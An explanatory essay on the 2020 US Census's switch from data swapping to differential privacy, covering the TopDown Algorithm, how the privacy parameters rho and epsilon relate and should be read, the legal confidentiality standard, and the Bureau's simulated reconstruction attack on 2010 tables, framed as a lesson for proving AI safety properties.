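# What the 2020 US Census shows about adopting provable guarantees, and what it means for AI safety

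## The census, its confidentiality duty and the guarantee it adopted

The US Constitution requires a count of the whole population every ten years. The Census Bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, carries out the count. In 2020 it found more than 331 million people in more than 140 million housing units, according to its handbook for data users, *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021).

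State totals determine how many seats each state holds in the House of Representatives, and so how many votes it has in the Electoral College. The states then redraw their voting districts using census blocks, the smallest areas for which the Bureau publishes figures. A block held 29 people on average in 2010. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) reports that census data help allocate at least 675 billion dollars in federal funds a year, and cites an independent estimate of 1.5 trillion. Local governments also use the figures to plan services. An expert panel noted in the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) that the smallest of these governments have no other reliable source.

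All these users want detail, but federal law forbids the Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. Before 1850, US marshals posted each household's answers in the town square. Congress passed the first protections for individual answers in 1879, and the present statute dates from 1954. The Bureau also has a practical reason to keep answers secret, since people who don't trust it to do so may not reply, and many missing replies would make the census less accurate.

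### Why the Bureau gave up swapping

Disclosure avoidance is the Bureau's name for any method that keeps published figures from revealing individuals. For the 1970 census, the Bureau withheld some tables, such as those covering fewer than five households. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau came to think that withholding tables did not protect people well enough. It turned to swapping for the 1990 census and kept that method through 2010.

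*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) describes how swapping worked in its later form. The Bureau was more likely to select households that stood out, such as those in tiny blocks or those whose residents differed from everyone around them. It then exchanged each selected household's records with those of a nearby household with the same number of people and adults. The total and voting-age populations of every block therefore stayed exactly as counted, but the data on race, sex and other characteristics became slightly wrong in places. Nobody outside the Bureau knew how many places were affected, because it kept the swap rate secret, along with its definition of "nearby".

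Swapping aimed at the households most at risk. It left most records where they were, and it assumed that a table of counts is a much safer thing to publish than a list of people. That assumption is false if there are enough tables. Take an invented block with three residents, and suppose the Bureau publishes five exact tables about it:

- by age, one child and two adults
- by sex, one male and two females
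- by race, two White residents and one Asian resident
- adults by race, two White
- males by race, one White

Both adults are White, so the child is Asian. The only male is White, so he must be an adult, which makes the other adult a woman and the child a girl. The block therefore consists of a White man, a White woman and an Asian girl, though no table has a row for an Asian girl. Anyone with a commercial database that lists a girl's name at an address on that block can now learn her race, which the database may not include.

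The Census Bureau compares this process to a giant Sudoku, in which each number already on the grid narrows the choices for the empty cells. From the 2010 census it published about 150 billion statistics, including the zeros in empty tables, on 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person. Mathematicians had known since 2003 that publishing so many statistics could reveal the underlying records. By the following decade, ordinary software could solve equations on that scale, and the Bureau concluded from a simulated attack on its own 2010 tables that the danger was practical.

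Swapping had a second weakness, which is more relevant here: the Bureau did not state how much protection it gave. In its 2010 documentation, the Bureau told users not to assume that a cell with a value of one or two revealed a specific individual, and it assured them of little more. It could not publish the details of the method, because an attacker who knew them could begin to undo the swaps. Researchers had no way to find out how much swapping had distorted their results.

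The case against swapping can be disputed. The National Academies panel pointed out that nobody outside the Bureau is known to have re-identified anyone from the swapped files, and that users had found the swapped data reasonable on their face. The panel also cited a 2023 paper by Bailie and colleagues that fits swapping into the framework of differential privacy. A proof of privacy for swapping may therefore be possible, though the Bureau had none when it made its choice.

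Going back to withholding tables would not have addressed the worry. Suppression has a formal guarantee, but as Abowd and colleagues explain, it holds only against an attacker who knows nothing relevant beyond the published tables. Learning a single hidden cell from another source can let the attacker undo an arbitrarily large part of the suppression pattern. That source may appear years after publication, when the agency can no longer do anything about it.

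### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which computer scientists devised in the mid-2000s, starts from a comparison. Take the real census file, and next to it a second file that is identical except that one person's record has other values in it. Run the publication procedure on both. If the results would come out nearly the same either way, a reader of those results can learn little about that person's answers, because the results hardly depend on them. The definition turns "nearly the same" into an inequality:

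$$P(M(x) \in E) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(x') \in E) + \delta$$

Here *M* is the publication procedure, which includes some randomness and so can give different results for the same input. The files *x* and *x′* differ in one record. *E* is any set of results that an attacker might find telling, for example "the published count is 4 or more". *P* is the probability of getting such a result, based only on the procedure's own random draws. The privacy-loss parameter ε (epsilon) is zero or larger, and *e*^ε is the greatest factor by which one person's record may raise the probability of any result. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, and since this holds for everybody's record, the published figures carry no information. As ε grows, the protection weakens and the figures can be more accurate.

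The inequality must hold for every pair of such files and every set *E*. Because the two files can be swapped, the factor limits how much a record can raise or lower a probability.

The remaining parameter, δ (delta), is a small amount by which the procedure may exceed the limit that ε sets. With δ = 0 the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. Otherwise, δ has to be tiny. A procedure that picks one of *N* people at random and publishes that person's whole record exposes somebody every time. Yet it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*N*, because changing one record alters the result only if that record is drawn, which happens with probability 1/*N*. A sensible δ is therefore well below 1/*N*, which is about three in a billion for the US population. The Bureau quoted its own figures at a δ of one in ten billion. Abowd and colleagues add that the protection from the noise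 they used weakens gradually as δ gets smaller and never fails in the all-or-nothing way of this example.

The inequality holds regardless of the attacker's computing power, cleverness or outside databases, including databases that do not exist yet. It also holds when the method is public, so the Bureau could publish its program code and parameters and had to hide only the random numbers it drew.

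### A block of ten people

Suppose a block has ten residents and the census asks each of them one yes/no question. An attacker already knows nine of the answers, three yes and six no, and wants to learn the tenth. The true count of yes answers is 4 if the tenth resident said yes and 3 if not, so if the Bureau publishes the exact count, the attacker learns that resident's answer.

Now suppose the Bureau first adds random noise to the count. The noise is zero with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at every step. Early versions of the Bureau's system used this type of noise, called two-sided geometric. One person's answer changes the true count by at most 1, and a shift of 1 changes any of these probabilities by at most a factor of 2. The procedure therefore satisfies the definition with *e*^ε = 2 (ε is about 0.69) and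 δ = 0.

Assume that the attacker began with no idea either way, at 50 per cent.

| Published count | Probability if the tenth resident said yes | Probability if no | Attacker's belief in "yes" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 33% |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 67% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 67% |

Counts further out lead to the same two probabilities. Whatever count the Bureau publishes, an attacker who already knew everything about the block except one fact ends up assigning that fact a probability of one-third or two-thirds.

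The guarantee limits how much an attacker's belief can change, so where the attacker ends up depends heavily on where they started. An attacker who was already 90 per cent sure of "yes" can rise to about 95 per cent or fall to about 82. In a real example from the Census Bureau, 89.4 per cent of people in Montana reported their race as White alone in 2010, so anybody can guess the race of a Montanan called Bob and probably be right. The guess would be just as good if Bob had never filled in the form. Differential privacy limits how much more a reader can learn because Bob's own record is in the file. It does not prevent guesses based on group statistics, and is not meant to, since the purpose of a census is to learn about groups.

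The noise makes the counts less accurate. In the example, the published count is exactly right one time in three and within two of the truth five times in six. The typical error (the standard deviation) is 2, or 20 per cent in a block of ten, which makes a single block's count nearly useless. When a hundred such blocks are added up, the errors partly cancel. The typical error is then 20 in a population of 1,000, or 2 per cent, so the count for a small town is still reasonably accurate.

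### Why losses add up, and why that calls for a budget

Each resident's answers feed into a great many of the tables a census publishes. Suppose the Bureau publishes the ten-person count in a second table, with fresh noise. The second figure can double the attacker's odds again, from two to one up to four to one, or 80 per cent. With ten tables the limit is 2 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1,024 to one, at which point the attacker is almost certain. This accumulation of privacy losses when an agency publishes several results about the same people is called composition. For pure differential privacy, the ε of the whole is at most the sum of the ε's of the parts.

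The sum is a worst case, because the odds reach 1,024 to one only if all ten noise draws point the same way. If the resident did answer yes, that happens less than 2 per cent of the time, and the attacker most often ends up with odds of four or sixteen to one. A method of accounting that allows a small probability of exceeding the bound can therefore give a much smaller total loss. The Bureau used such a method, zero-concentrated differential privacy, which measures loss on a second scale, ρ (rho), that suits noise drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Values of ρ also add across tables, and each ρ translates into a range of pairs of ε and δ.

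Older methods such as swapping and suppression also protect less as the agency publishes more tables, but nobody can say how much less, and suppression may fail all at once. With differential privacy, the agency can calculate the total privacy loss in advance.

If every table gives up some privacy and the losses add up, an agency that keeps publishing without a limit will eventually reveal everything. To promise a level of protection, it has to set a total, the privacy-loss budget, and divide it among all the statistics it plans to publish. Giving one table a larger share reduces the noise in that table but leaves less of the budget for the others. People who draw voting districts want the budget to go to blocks and fine categories of race, while those who estimate populations between censuses would rather it went to counties and detail on age. Because the total has to cover everything, the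 Bureau also had to know its full list of tables before it could finish the system, as it said in its operational plan. It had never faced quite that requirement under swapping.

### The TopDown Algorithm

The Bureau's system for the main 2020 files is the TopDown Algorithm, and it works in two steps.

The first step adds the noise. The system tallies the edited file of confidential responses at every level of geography: the nation, states, counties, tracts (neighbourhoods of a few thousand people), groups of blocks, and single blocks. It then adds a random whole number to each tally, drawn from a discrete Gaussian distribution whose spread depends on the tally's share of the budget. The results are the noisy measurements. The Bureau added no noise to a few figures, notably the total population of each state, which it published exactly as counted. It calls these figures invariants, and the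 privacy accounting does not cover them.

Noisy counts can be negative or fail to add up, which makes them hard to use in a census. The Census Bureau gives a made-up example of a block of ten people, one child and nine adults. The noise draws are −2 for children, +1 for adults and +1 for the total. The noisy table therefore shows −1 children, 10 adults and 11 people in all, although −1 and 10 add up to 9.

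The second step makes the numbers consistent. The system starts with the national figures and works down, which gives the algorithm its name. It adjusts the state figures so that they add up to the national figures while staying as close as possible to their own noisy measurements, then does the same for the counties in each state, and so on down to the blocks. Along the way it removes negative numbers and fractions. The Census Bureau's short guide to the algorithm, *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census* (2023), explains that the system finally converts the block figures into a file of artificial records, one for each person, from which the Bureau's ordinary software makes the published tables.

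The second step can do this without weakening the privacy guarantee because, under differential privacy, post-processing cannot add to the privacy loss. Post-processing is any computation on the noisy results that does not use the confidential data again. An attacker with the noisy results could run the same computation, so anything it reveals could already be learned from them. This property does not guarantee that the adjusted numbers stay accurate, and removing negative values does bias some of them.

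For the redistricting data, the system had to produce a value for each of 2,016 combinations of characteristics in each of about 5.9 million blocks. That is nearly 12 billion values for 331 million people, so the great majority of the true values are zero. Nobody had tried differential privacy on a national census before, though the Bureau had some experience with it from OnTheMap, a web tool that since 2008 has mapped where workers live and work.

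### From announcement to ban

In the autumn of 2017 the Bureau told its scientific advisory committee that it planned to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. In 2019 it ran the new system on the 2010 responses and released the results as test data, so that users could compare them with the published 2010 tables. The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020) records a workshop on those files. The Bureau settled the parameters for the redistricting data in June 2021, with a total privacy-loss budget of ρ = 2.63, and published the data that August. The other main files followed from 2023 onwards. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an administrative order that took effect on June 4, 2026, forbids the Bureau to add random noise to any statistical product. The order applies to new products, and the 2020 figures stand as published.

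No one had found an error in the theorem in those nine years, and the department does not allege one in its order. In a leaflet for the public, *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data*, the Census Bureau had promised to add enough noise to protect people but not so much that it damaged the statistics. The proof bears only on the protection of people, and even there somebody has to decide how much is enough. The Bureau also had to judge what millions of users needed from the statistics, and to explain and defend that judgement. Some researchers now want to prove safety properties of AI systems in a similar spirit, and they would need institutions to adopt the proofs. What does an institution take on when it adopts a proven guarantee?

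## Explaining what the privacy parameter means

An agency that adopts differential privacy has to explain its privacy parameter, ε. In 2021 the Bureau announced a total privacy loss of ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data, compared with 0.69 for the noise in the ten-person block above. In its public explainer, *differential privacy*, the Bureau wrote that with its noise "no one can reliably associate the published data with a specific person or household". The Bureau could defend both statements, but few readers of a press release would work through the steps needed to do so.

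### What 19.61 permits

Read literally, the guarantee provides almost no protection, because it lets one person's record multiply an attacker's odds by up to *e*^19.61, or about 328 million. Suppose an attacker thinks there is one chance in a million that a woman called Jessie gave one particular set of answers rather than another. If the published results moved the odds by the full factor, the attacker would become 99.7 per cent sure that she did.

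Serious readers came away with this impression. In a report on the system for the Bureau, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calculated that ε = 19.61 would let an attacker who accepts one false alarm in a hundred detect the true record 99.9999997 per cent of the time. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) cites that calculation and two papers that questioned the protection because ε was so large. JASON's arithmetic was correct, and the group noted that the conversion to ε had loosened the limit.

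The upper limit on an attacker's gain can be far above the usual gain. In the ten-person block the two were equal, because with two-sided geometric noise every count the Bureau might publish shifts the odds by the full factor of 2. The 2020 system used Gaussian noise, whose probabilities fall slowly near the centre and increasingly fast further out. Most draws therefore land near the centre and shift the odds only a little, but a rare extreme draw can shift them a lot. That shift has no upper limit, so no finite ε covers every draw, and a guarantee for Gaussian noise also needs a δ.

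How rare they are can be worked out from a result in Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, a guide to the Bureau's parameters written mostly by its own staff. Let *L* be the natural logarithm of the factor by which the published results shift the odds towards the true record. For Gaussian noise, *L* itself follows a bell curve, and ρ fixes both its mean and its variance:

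$$L \sim N(\rho,\; 2\rho)$$

At the Bureau's ρ of 2.63, *L* has a mean of 2.63 and a standard deviation of 2.29. The factor is below *e*^2.63, or about 14, half the time, and it exceeds 2,900 one time in a hundred. *L* is negative one time in eight, and in those cases the evidence points away from the truth. A value of 19.61 is more than seven standard deviations above the mean, and the probability that *L* reaches it is less than one in ten trillion.

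So the attacker with the one-in-a-million suspicion would typically end up at 14 in a million, and would stay below 0.3 per cent in 99 cases out of 100. The literal reading is far too pessimistic for that attacker. It is less wrong for one who begins at even odds between two candidate records, because a factor of 14 raises even odds to 93 per cent. That is a high figure, even though it describes a worst case in which the attacker knows the answers of everybody else in the country and the two records differ in everything the tables measure.

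### How a ρ of 2.63 became an ε of 19.61

The Bureau measured privacy loss in ρ, with about 2.56 for data on persons and 0.07 for data on housing units. It then converted the result to ε for publication, and the published ε is large mostly because of the conversion.

The simplest conversion starts from a bound on how often *L* can exceed a given ε. For any procedure with privacy loss ρ, and any ε larger than ρ,

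$$P(L > \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-(\varepsilon-\rho)^2/(4\rho)}$$

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, solve for ε, and the result is

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With ρ = 2.63, ε is 18.2 at the Bureau's δ of one in ten billion. It would be 14.7 at a δ of one in a million and 11.2 at one in a thousand, with exactly the same noise. As Terada and colleagues point out, there is no settled rule for how small δ has to be, so an agency could make its ε look better by choosing a larger δ. The Bureau cautiously chose a very small δ, so it had to publish a very large ε.

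Terada and colleagues tried tighter formulas than this one. The tightest lowers 18.2 to 17.44 and reproduces the figures in the Bureau's own budget document. Abowd and colleagues named an older formula in their paper on the TopDown Algorithm, but the program code uses the tighter one, which outsiders could discover only because the Bureau had published the code.

The remaining gap is between two figures the Bureau gives for the same data, 17.44 in the budget document and 19.61 in the press release.

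| | Persons | Housing units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss as ρ | 2.56 | 0.07 | 2.63 |
| Convert each part to ε, then add | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |
| Add the ρ values, then convert | | | 17.44 |

The difference comes from the square root in the conversion formula. The square roots of 2.56 and 0.07 add up to 1.86, but the square root of 2.56 + 0.07 is only 1.62. As with the ten tables about one block, the sum of the ε values is a worst case. It is a valid limit if δ is also doubled, but a loose one. Since ε is an exponent, the extra 2.17 multiplies the permitted change in the odds by almost nine.

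The value also depends on whether the two files being compared differ by a changed record or by an added or removed one. Changing a record moves a person from one cell of a table to another, which alters two counts, while adding or removing a record alters only one. For simple counts with Gaussian noise, the changed-record version therefore gives twice the ρ. The Bureau used that version because it had published the exact national total of 331,449,281, which would reveal that a record had been added or removed. *PHSafe* (2025), which describes the system for a supplementary file on households, lists both figures for each table. It reports that staff stressed the changed-record figures, the right ones for a census with a fixed total, when they explained the guarantee to the Bureau's policy committee. The committee still had to learn that the same noise had two privacy losses.

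### What an attacker could detect

Statisticians have a more familiar way to express this. An attacker has the published results and must decide which of two files produced them. The files are identical except for Jessie's record. The attacker picks a rule for when to declare that the second file is the real one. That declaration is a detection if the second file is real and a false alarm if the first is. A rule that ignores the published results has equal detection and false alarm rates, so the attacker's gain from the census is the amount by which the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate.

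Kifer and colleagues estimated the best possible detection rates for the redistricting data. They simulated the noise a million times for each of the two files, using the Bureau's actual division of the budget, and applied the most powerful test for telling the two apart. The continuous bell curve gives the same rates to two decimal places.

| False alarms the attacker accepts | Detections, simulated noise | Upper limit proved from ρ alone | Upper limit from the published ε and δ |
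|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 70% | over 99.99999% |
| 5% | 74% | 95% | over 99.99999% |
| 10% | 84% | 96% | over 99.99999% |

The three columns describe the same system, but their calculations use different amounts of information about it. A limit based on ρ alone has to hold for every procedure with that ρ, including one that uses its whole privacy budget to expose Jessie, whereas the TopDown Algorithm spread its budget over millions of counts. The limits in the last column use even less information, since a single pair of ε and δ is one point on a curve of such pairs. Kifer and colleagues compare using one point to studying an elephant by a single hair on its tail. The simulated rates are the most realistic, but they are estimates. Terada and colleagues note that nobody has proved that the smooth Gaussian curve is a strict limit for the whole-number noise the Bureau added.

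How alarming a detection rate of 74 per cent is depends on how likely a person was to have the characteristic before the attacker tested for it. Suppose that probability is one in a hundred and the test has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. A person the test flags then has only a 13 per cent chance of having the characteristic. If the initial probability were 50 per cent, a flag would raise it to 94 per cent.

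Most attackers also wouldn't need to learn the whole record. Kifer and colleagues worked out separate guarantees for narrower questions by adding up only the parts of the budget that affect each one. If Jessie only wants to hide which block she lives on, and her block group is already common knowledge, the county and state counts don't matter. They would be the same whichever block she lived on. The last column of the table below gives the median factor by which the odds are multiplied, calculated from the formula for *L*.

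| What Jessie wants to keep secret | ρ that applies | Detections at 5% false alarms | Typical factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her block within her block group | 0.11 | 12% | 1.1 |
| That block, and whether she is of voting age | 0.56 | 28% | 1.7 |
| Her block within her tract | 0.93 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Her race | 0.95 | 40% | 2.6 |
| Her race, and her block within her tract | 1.32 | 49% | 3.7 |
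| Her whole record | 2.63 | 74% | 14 |

An attacker who started at even odds about Jessie's race would typically end at 72 per cent. This table is probably the best explanation of the parameter so far, because it covers questions a member of the public might ask. But it doesn't provide an official headline figure, because the law protects every answer on the form, and Jessie is entitled to object to any inference from her answers, including one she only thinks of later. If an agency quoted only the less alarming rows, it would be deciding for her what counts as a secret.

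### What the attacker would have learned anyway

Kifer and colleagues also restate the guarantee in terms of belief. They compare what an attacker concludes about Jessie from the real census with what the attacker would conclude if the Bureau had first replaced her record. The replacement is drawn at random from the attacker's own best guess about her, given everybody else's data. Under pure differential privacy, the probability the attacker assigns to any statement about Jessie differs between the two cases by a factor of at most *e*^ε. This is true whatever the attacker believed at the start.

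With Gaussian noise, the promise is weaker, because a large gap between the two cases is guaranteed to be improbable only if the attacker's starting beliefs are correct. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a group of 100 people, all of them Hispanic. The attacker gives one member, Jessie, a one per cent chance of being Hispanic and wrongly believes that the other 99 are not. The agency publishes a noisy count of 101.3. On the attacker's assumptions, the noise must have been 100.3 if Jessie is Hispanic and 101.3 if not. Both values are extremely improbable, but 100.3 is vastly less so, and the attacker becomes almost certain that Jessie is Hispanic. In the comparison case, the attacker would have stayed at one per cent.

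A sensible attacker would conclude that their starting beliefs were wrong. Kifer and colleagues call the result a perceived breach rather than a real one, which seems fair. But someone whose certainty about Jessie is unjustified can still act on it if they happen to be right. Differential privacy is commonly described as making "no assumptions about the attacker", and that description needs this qualification for the version the Bureau used.

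### Putting the answer back on the familiar scale

Detection rates are easy to understand, but an agency can't compare them directly with the ε values that other organisations publish. Terada and colleagues propose a way to translate them. Take a false-alarm rate α, and let *g* be the highest detection rate that the guarantee allows at that α. Then find the smallest ε for which pure differential privacy would allow detections at the rate *g* as well. They call this the operationally equivalent ε:

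$$\varepsilon_\alpha = \max\left\{\ln\frac{g}{\alpha},\;\; \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-g}\right\}$$

There are two terms because pure differential privacy limits both the ratio of detections to false alarms and the ratio of correct all-clears to missed detections. At α = 5 per cent, the limit proved from ρ is *g* = 94.7 per cent. The two terms are 2.94 and 2.88, so the equivalent ε is the larger, 2.94. It is 4.25 at α = 1 per cent and 3.18 at 10 per cent. With the Gaussian approximation instead of the proved limit, the values fall to 2.70 at 5 per cent, 3.89 at 1 per cent and 2.13 at 10 per cent. Terada and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge the census mainly by the figure of 19.61.

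They are right about that, but 2.94 would also mislead people if it became the new headline figure. It matches the guarantee at only one false-alarm rate. The census data do not satisfy pure differential privacy with ε = 2.94, or with any finite ε, because the noise is Gaussian. The figure also applies only when comparing files that agree on everything the Bureau published without noise.

The equivalent ε also depends on the false-alarm rate, α. A rate of 5 per cent is too high for somebody who searches the whole census for a rare kind of person, because it would produce more than 16 million false alarms. At one false alarm in a million, the Gaussian approximation gives an equivalent ε of about 8.8, although the detection rate is then only 0.7 per cent. Terada and colleagues argue that α has a plain meaning for an attack, which δ lacks, and that an agency should report a range of values.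 For false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent, the equivalent ε ranges from 2.93 to 4.25. The agency still has to choose the interval of false-alarm rates, and a critic could reasonably ask for a wider one.

Their template for a report combines that range with the original ρ and a statement that the method can't expose a record outright. This is a compromise between reporting one pair of ε and δ, which loses too much information, and reporting a full curve, which loses none but is hard for readers to interpret and compare. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, points out both problems in its guidance.

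### The limit can fall after publication

Everything so far takes the Bureau's ρ as given. The Bureau had asked whether its noise protected people better than the published guarantee implied, and *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (Su, Su and Wang, 2024) found that it did. The paper analyses the later, more detailed file on demographic and housing characteristics, and tracks the full trade-off between false alarms and detections as the privacy losses from many tables add up. The Bureau's method keeps only a summary of that trade-off at each step, so its bound on the total privacy loss becomes looser as the steps accumulate.

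*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) shows that the improvement lowers ε for the national counts from 2.63 to 2.32, at a δ of one in a hundred billion. (This 2.63 is an ε for one level of geography and matches the total ρ for redistricting only by chance.) Alternatively, the Bureau could have kept its stated protection and added less noise, which would have cut the mean squared error by about 10 per cent and the typical error by about 5 per cent. That would have been welcome, but it would hardly have changed a data user's opinion of the system.

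The calculation also took a lot of computing time. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) presents a faster method and reports that the earlier one took about 1,000 hours of processor time for each way of dividing the budget, and that the file has 946 such divisions. At that rate, all of them would take nearly a million hours.

A published ε is therefore the best limit anyone has proved so far. It can fall years later, without any change to the data, if mathematicians find a better proof. People who read 19.61 as a measured leak mistook an upper limit for a measurement. Until a better proof is found, an agency that relies on a loose one to meet a stated ε has to add more noise than it needs.

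### The same parameter as accuracy

Most users of census data care more about errors in the counts than about ε. The two are related, because the standard deviation of the noise in a count is one divided by the square root of the ρ assigned to it. Kifer and colleagues list the share of the privacy budget assigned to each type of count, so anyone can calculate the amount of noise.

- The total population of a county has noise with a standard deviation of about 2 people.
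- So does each of the 126 combinations of race and Hispanic origin in a tract or block group.
- For the same 126 combinations in a county, it is about 23 people.
- For the total population of a single block, it is about 89 people, which is more than most blocks contain.

These figures describe the noisy measurements before post-processing. The last figure differs from the error in the published block totals because the system also uses the other measurements to determine those totals. The list shows why ρ = 2.63 does not correspond to a single level of accuracy. The Bureau gave blocks 4 per cent of the budget for persons and used nearly all of that on the finest breakdown of characteristics, leaving almost nothing for directly measuring each block's total.

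*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) states that no single number could express the benefit of a census. The Bureau instead worked with users to develop accuracy measures for different purposes, and used them to adjust the system. This was sensible, but it made the public argument lopsided, because privacy had one number, which looked alarming, while accuracy had many, and each user looked for the one that mattered to them. A county planner and a person drawing districts from census blocks could read the same documentation carefully and form opposite opinions of the system.

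Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of ρ, so to halve the noise in every count, the Bureau would have had to raise ρ fourfold, to about 10.5. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the best attacker would then detect Jessie's whole record 99.8 per cent of the time, up from 74 per cent. Doubling the noise instead would have lowered the detection rate to 31 per cent and raised the noise in a county's total from about 2 people to about 4. People who understand these figures can still disagree about which of the three settings is best.

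### Would a better explanation have settled the dispute?

Instead of publishing an ε of 19.61, the Bureau could have said that an attacker who knows everybody else's answers, and accepts 5 per cent false alarms, could detect Jessie's race 40 per cent of the time and her whole record 74 per cent of the time. That would have changed the minds of critics who inferred from the size of ε that the protection was meaningless, because they had been misled by a conversion.

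It would not have satisfied everyone who worried about privacy, though, because a reader might follow every step and still find 74 per cent too high. Kifer and colleagues concede that at this ρ the guarantees about an attacker's beliefs "do not appear to be strong" for the record as a whole, and they turn to the narrower questions for reassurance.

The explanation would have changed nothing for people who objected to the noise, since the counts would have been the same. It might even have strengthened their case, because if the protection was much better than the parameter of 19.61 implied, they could argue that the Bureau had room to give some of it up for accuracy.

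Other critics rejected what ε measures. It does not cover guesses from group statistics, such as the guess about Bob in Montana. No value of ε measures absolute risk, which is how much a stranger can find out about someone by any route. Jarmin and colleagues compare several ways of measuring risk against a list of desirable properties. They find that no measure can have all of these properties and that the comparison behind differential privacy has the most. Most of them work for the Bureau, and the result depends on which properties are on the list, but they show that people can understand the measure and still argue about it.

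In the same paper, Jarmin and colleagues respond to Hotz and colleagues, who had called for a moratorium on differential privacy. One of Hotz and colleagues' complaints was that it prevents researchers from computing "an essentially unconstrained number of statistics" from the data. Jarmin and colleagues reply that any method that protects confidentiality does this, because accurate answers to unlimited questions would amount to publishing the confidential file. The reply is mathematically sound. It also confirms that the complaint was about accepting any limit, which is separate from what ε means.

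Some people also doubted that the Bureau had needed a new method. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* disputes the simulated attack that had persuaded the Bureau, because 54 per cent of the reconstructed records matched nobody. Abowd and Hawes report that 91.8 per cent of the records agreed with the confidential file, but for most adults they count an age as correct if it falls in the right band of two to five years. This disagreement is about how much danger the old tables posed, so a clearer account of ε would not help to resolve it.

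Clarity may even have made opposition more likely. Under swapping, the Bureau had no parameter to explain, and its assurances were inconsistent. As Abowd and Hawes point out, it refused to identify any area of fewer than 100,000 people in its 2010 sample of individual records, yet it relied on swapping to protect tables for blocks that averaged 29 people. Few people objected, and Jarmin and colleagues say that the secrecy left users generally unaware that the Bureau had altered the data. Once the Bureau published its code, parameters and test files, anyone could see the noise and argue about it.

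The June 2026 order is the clearest evidence that explaining ε could not have settled the matter alone. The Department of Commerce banned random noise rather than asking for a smaller or larger ε, and no value of ε would comply with that ban.

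## What the proof left out

A value of ε measures protection only as the theorem behind it defines protection, and that definition left two gaps. The census law forbids a kind of disclosure that differential privacy does not define. The Bureau also published certain figures without noise, which the standard definition of differential privacy does not allow at any finite ε.

### "Can be identified"

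The Bureau's duty comes from Title 13 of the United States Code. Section 9 forbids "any publication whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" under that title "can be identified". Section 8 permits aggregate statistics that "do not disclose the information reported by, or on behalf of, any particular respondent".

Each of these is a yes-or-no test, whereas differential privacy limits the factor by which one record can change the odds. Congress did not say how sure a reader must be before a person's data "can be identified". If any gain in confidence counts, the Bureau can publish nothing useful, because every informative statistic changes somebody's odds a little. If only certainty counts, the Bureau could lawfully publish a table that left an attacker 99 per cent sure of someone's race.

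Jarmin and colleagues point out that the federal statistical system has acknowledged since 1978 that every release from confidential data carries some risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept. At the Bureau, this fell to the policy committee that also set the privacy-loss budget. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel and Leclerc, 2020), a paper by two of the Bureau's scientists, describes disclosure avoidance as a way to limit the disclosures that section 9 prohibits, as that committee interprets it. The theorem applies only after the committee has interpreted the law. Mathematicians can prove that the system keeps privacy loss within a ρ of 2.63, but they can't prove that Congress intended that limit.

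The definition fits the statute rather well in another respect. The law protects "the data furnished by" a person, not every fact about that person. Differential privacy makes the same distinction, so it permits the guess about Bob in Montana.

Abowd and Hawes defend that line with an example from medicine. In 1954 a study of 187,866 American men linked smoking to death from lung cancer. An insurer can use that finding today to charge a higher premium to a smoker born in 1990, but the study can't have leaked his data, because he was not alive to take part. The inference also doesn't depend on any one participant's record, since the study would have found the same link without that record.

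An older definition would have forbidden such inferences. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a disclosure happens whenever published statistics let someone determine a person's characteristics more accurately than they could otherwise. Dwork and Naor later proved that no limit on this kind of disclosure can hold against every attacker, whatever they already know. An agency that tried to meet the definition anyway would have to suppress general findings such as the one about smoking.

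Still, Dalenius's definition is probably closer to what ordinary people understand by a promise of confidentiality. If a landlord works out a tenant's ethnicity from tables about her neighbourhood, it won't much comfort her that he would have reached the same conclusion if she had never filled in the form.

The distinction is also hard to apply to small groups. Jarmin and colleagues imagine a dataset showing that all ten of the 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one postal area have cancer. This is a group statistic, but it reveals every man's diagnosis, and they count it as a breach. Noise with a typical error of 2 would hide whether any one of the ten was an exception, but a reader could still conclude that most of them were ill.

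### The attack on the 2010 tables

The Bureau justified changing its method by citing its simulated attack on the 2010 census, so it mattered whether that attack identified people or only made good guesses about groups. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack in full. The team took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and solved for a list of individual records that would produce them, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The list had no names, and the Bureau does not regard such a reconstruction as a disclosure in itself. The team then matched the records to people in an outside file by block, sex and age, and inferred each person's race and ethnicity from the matching record.

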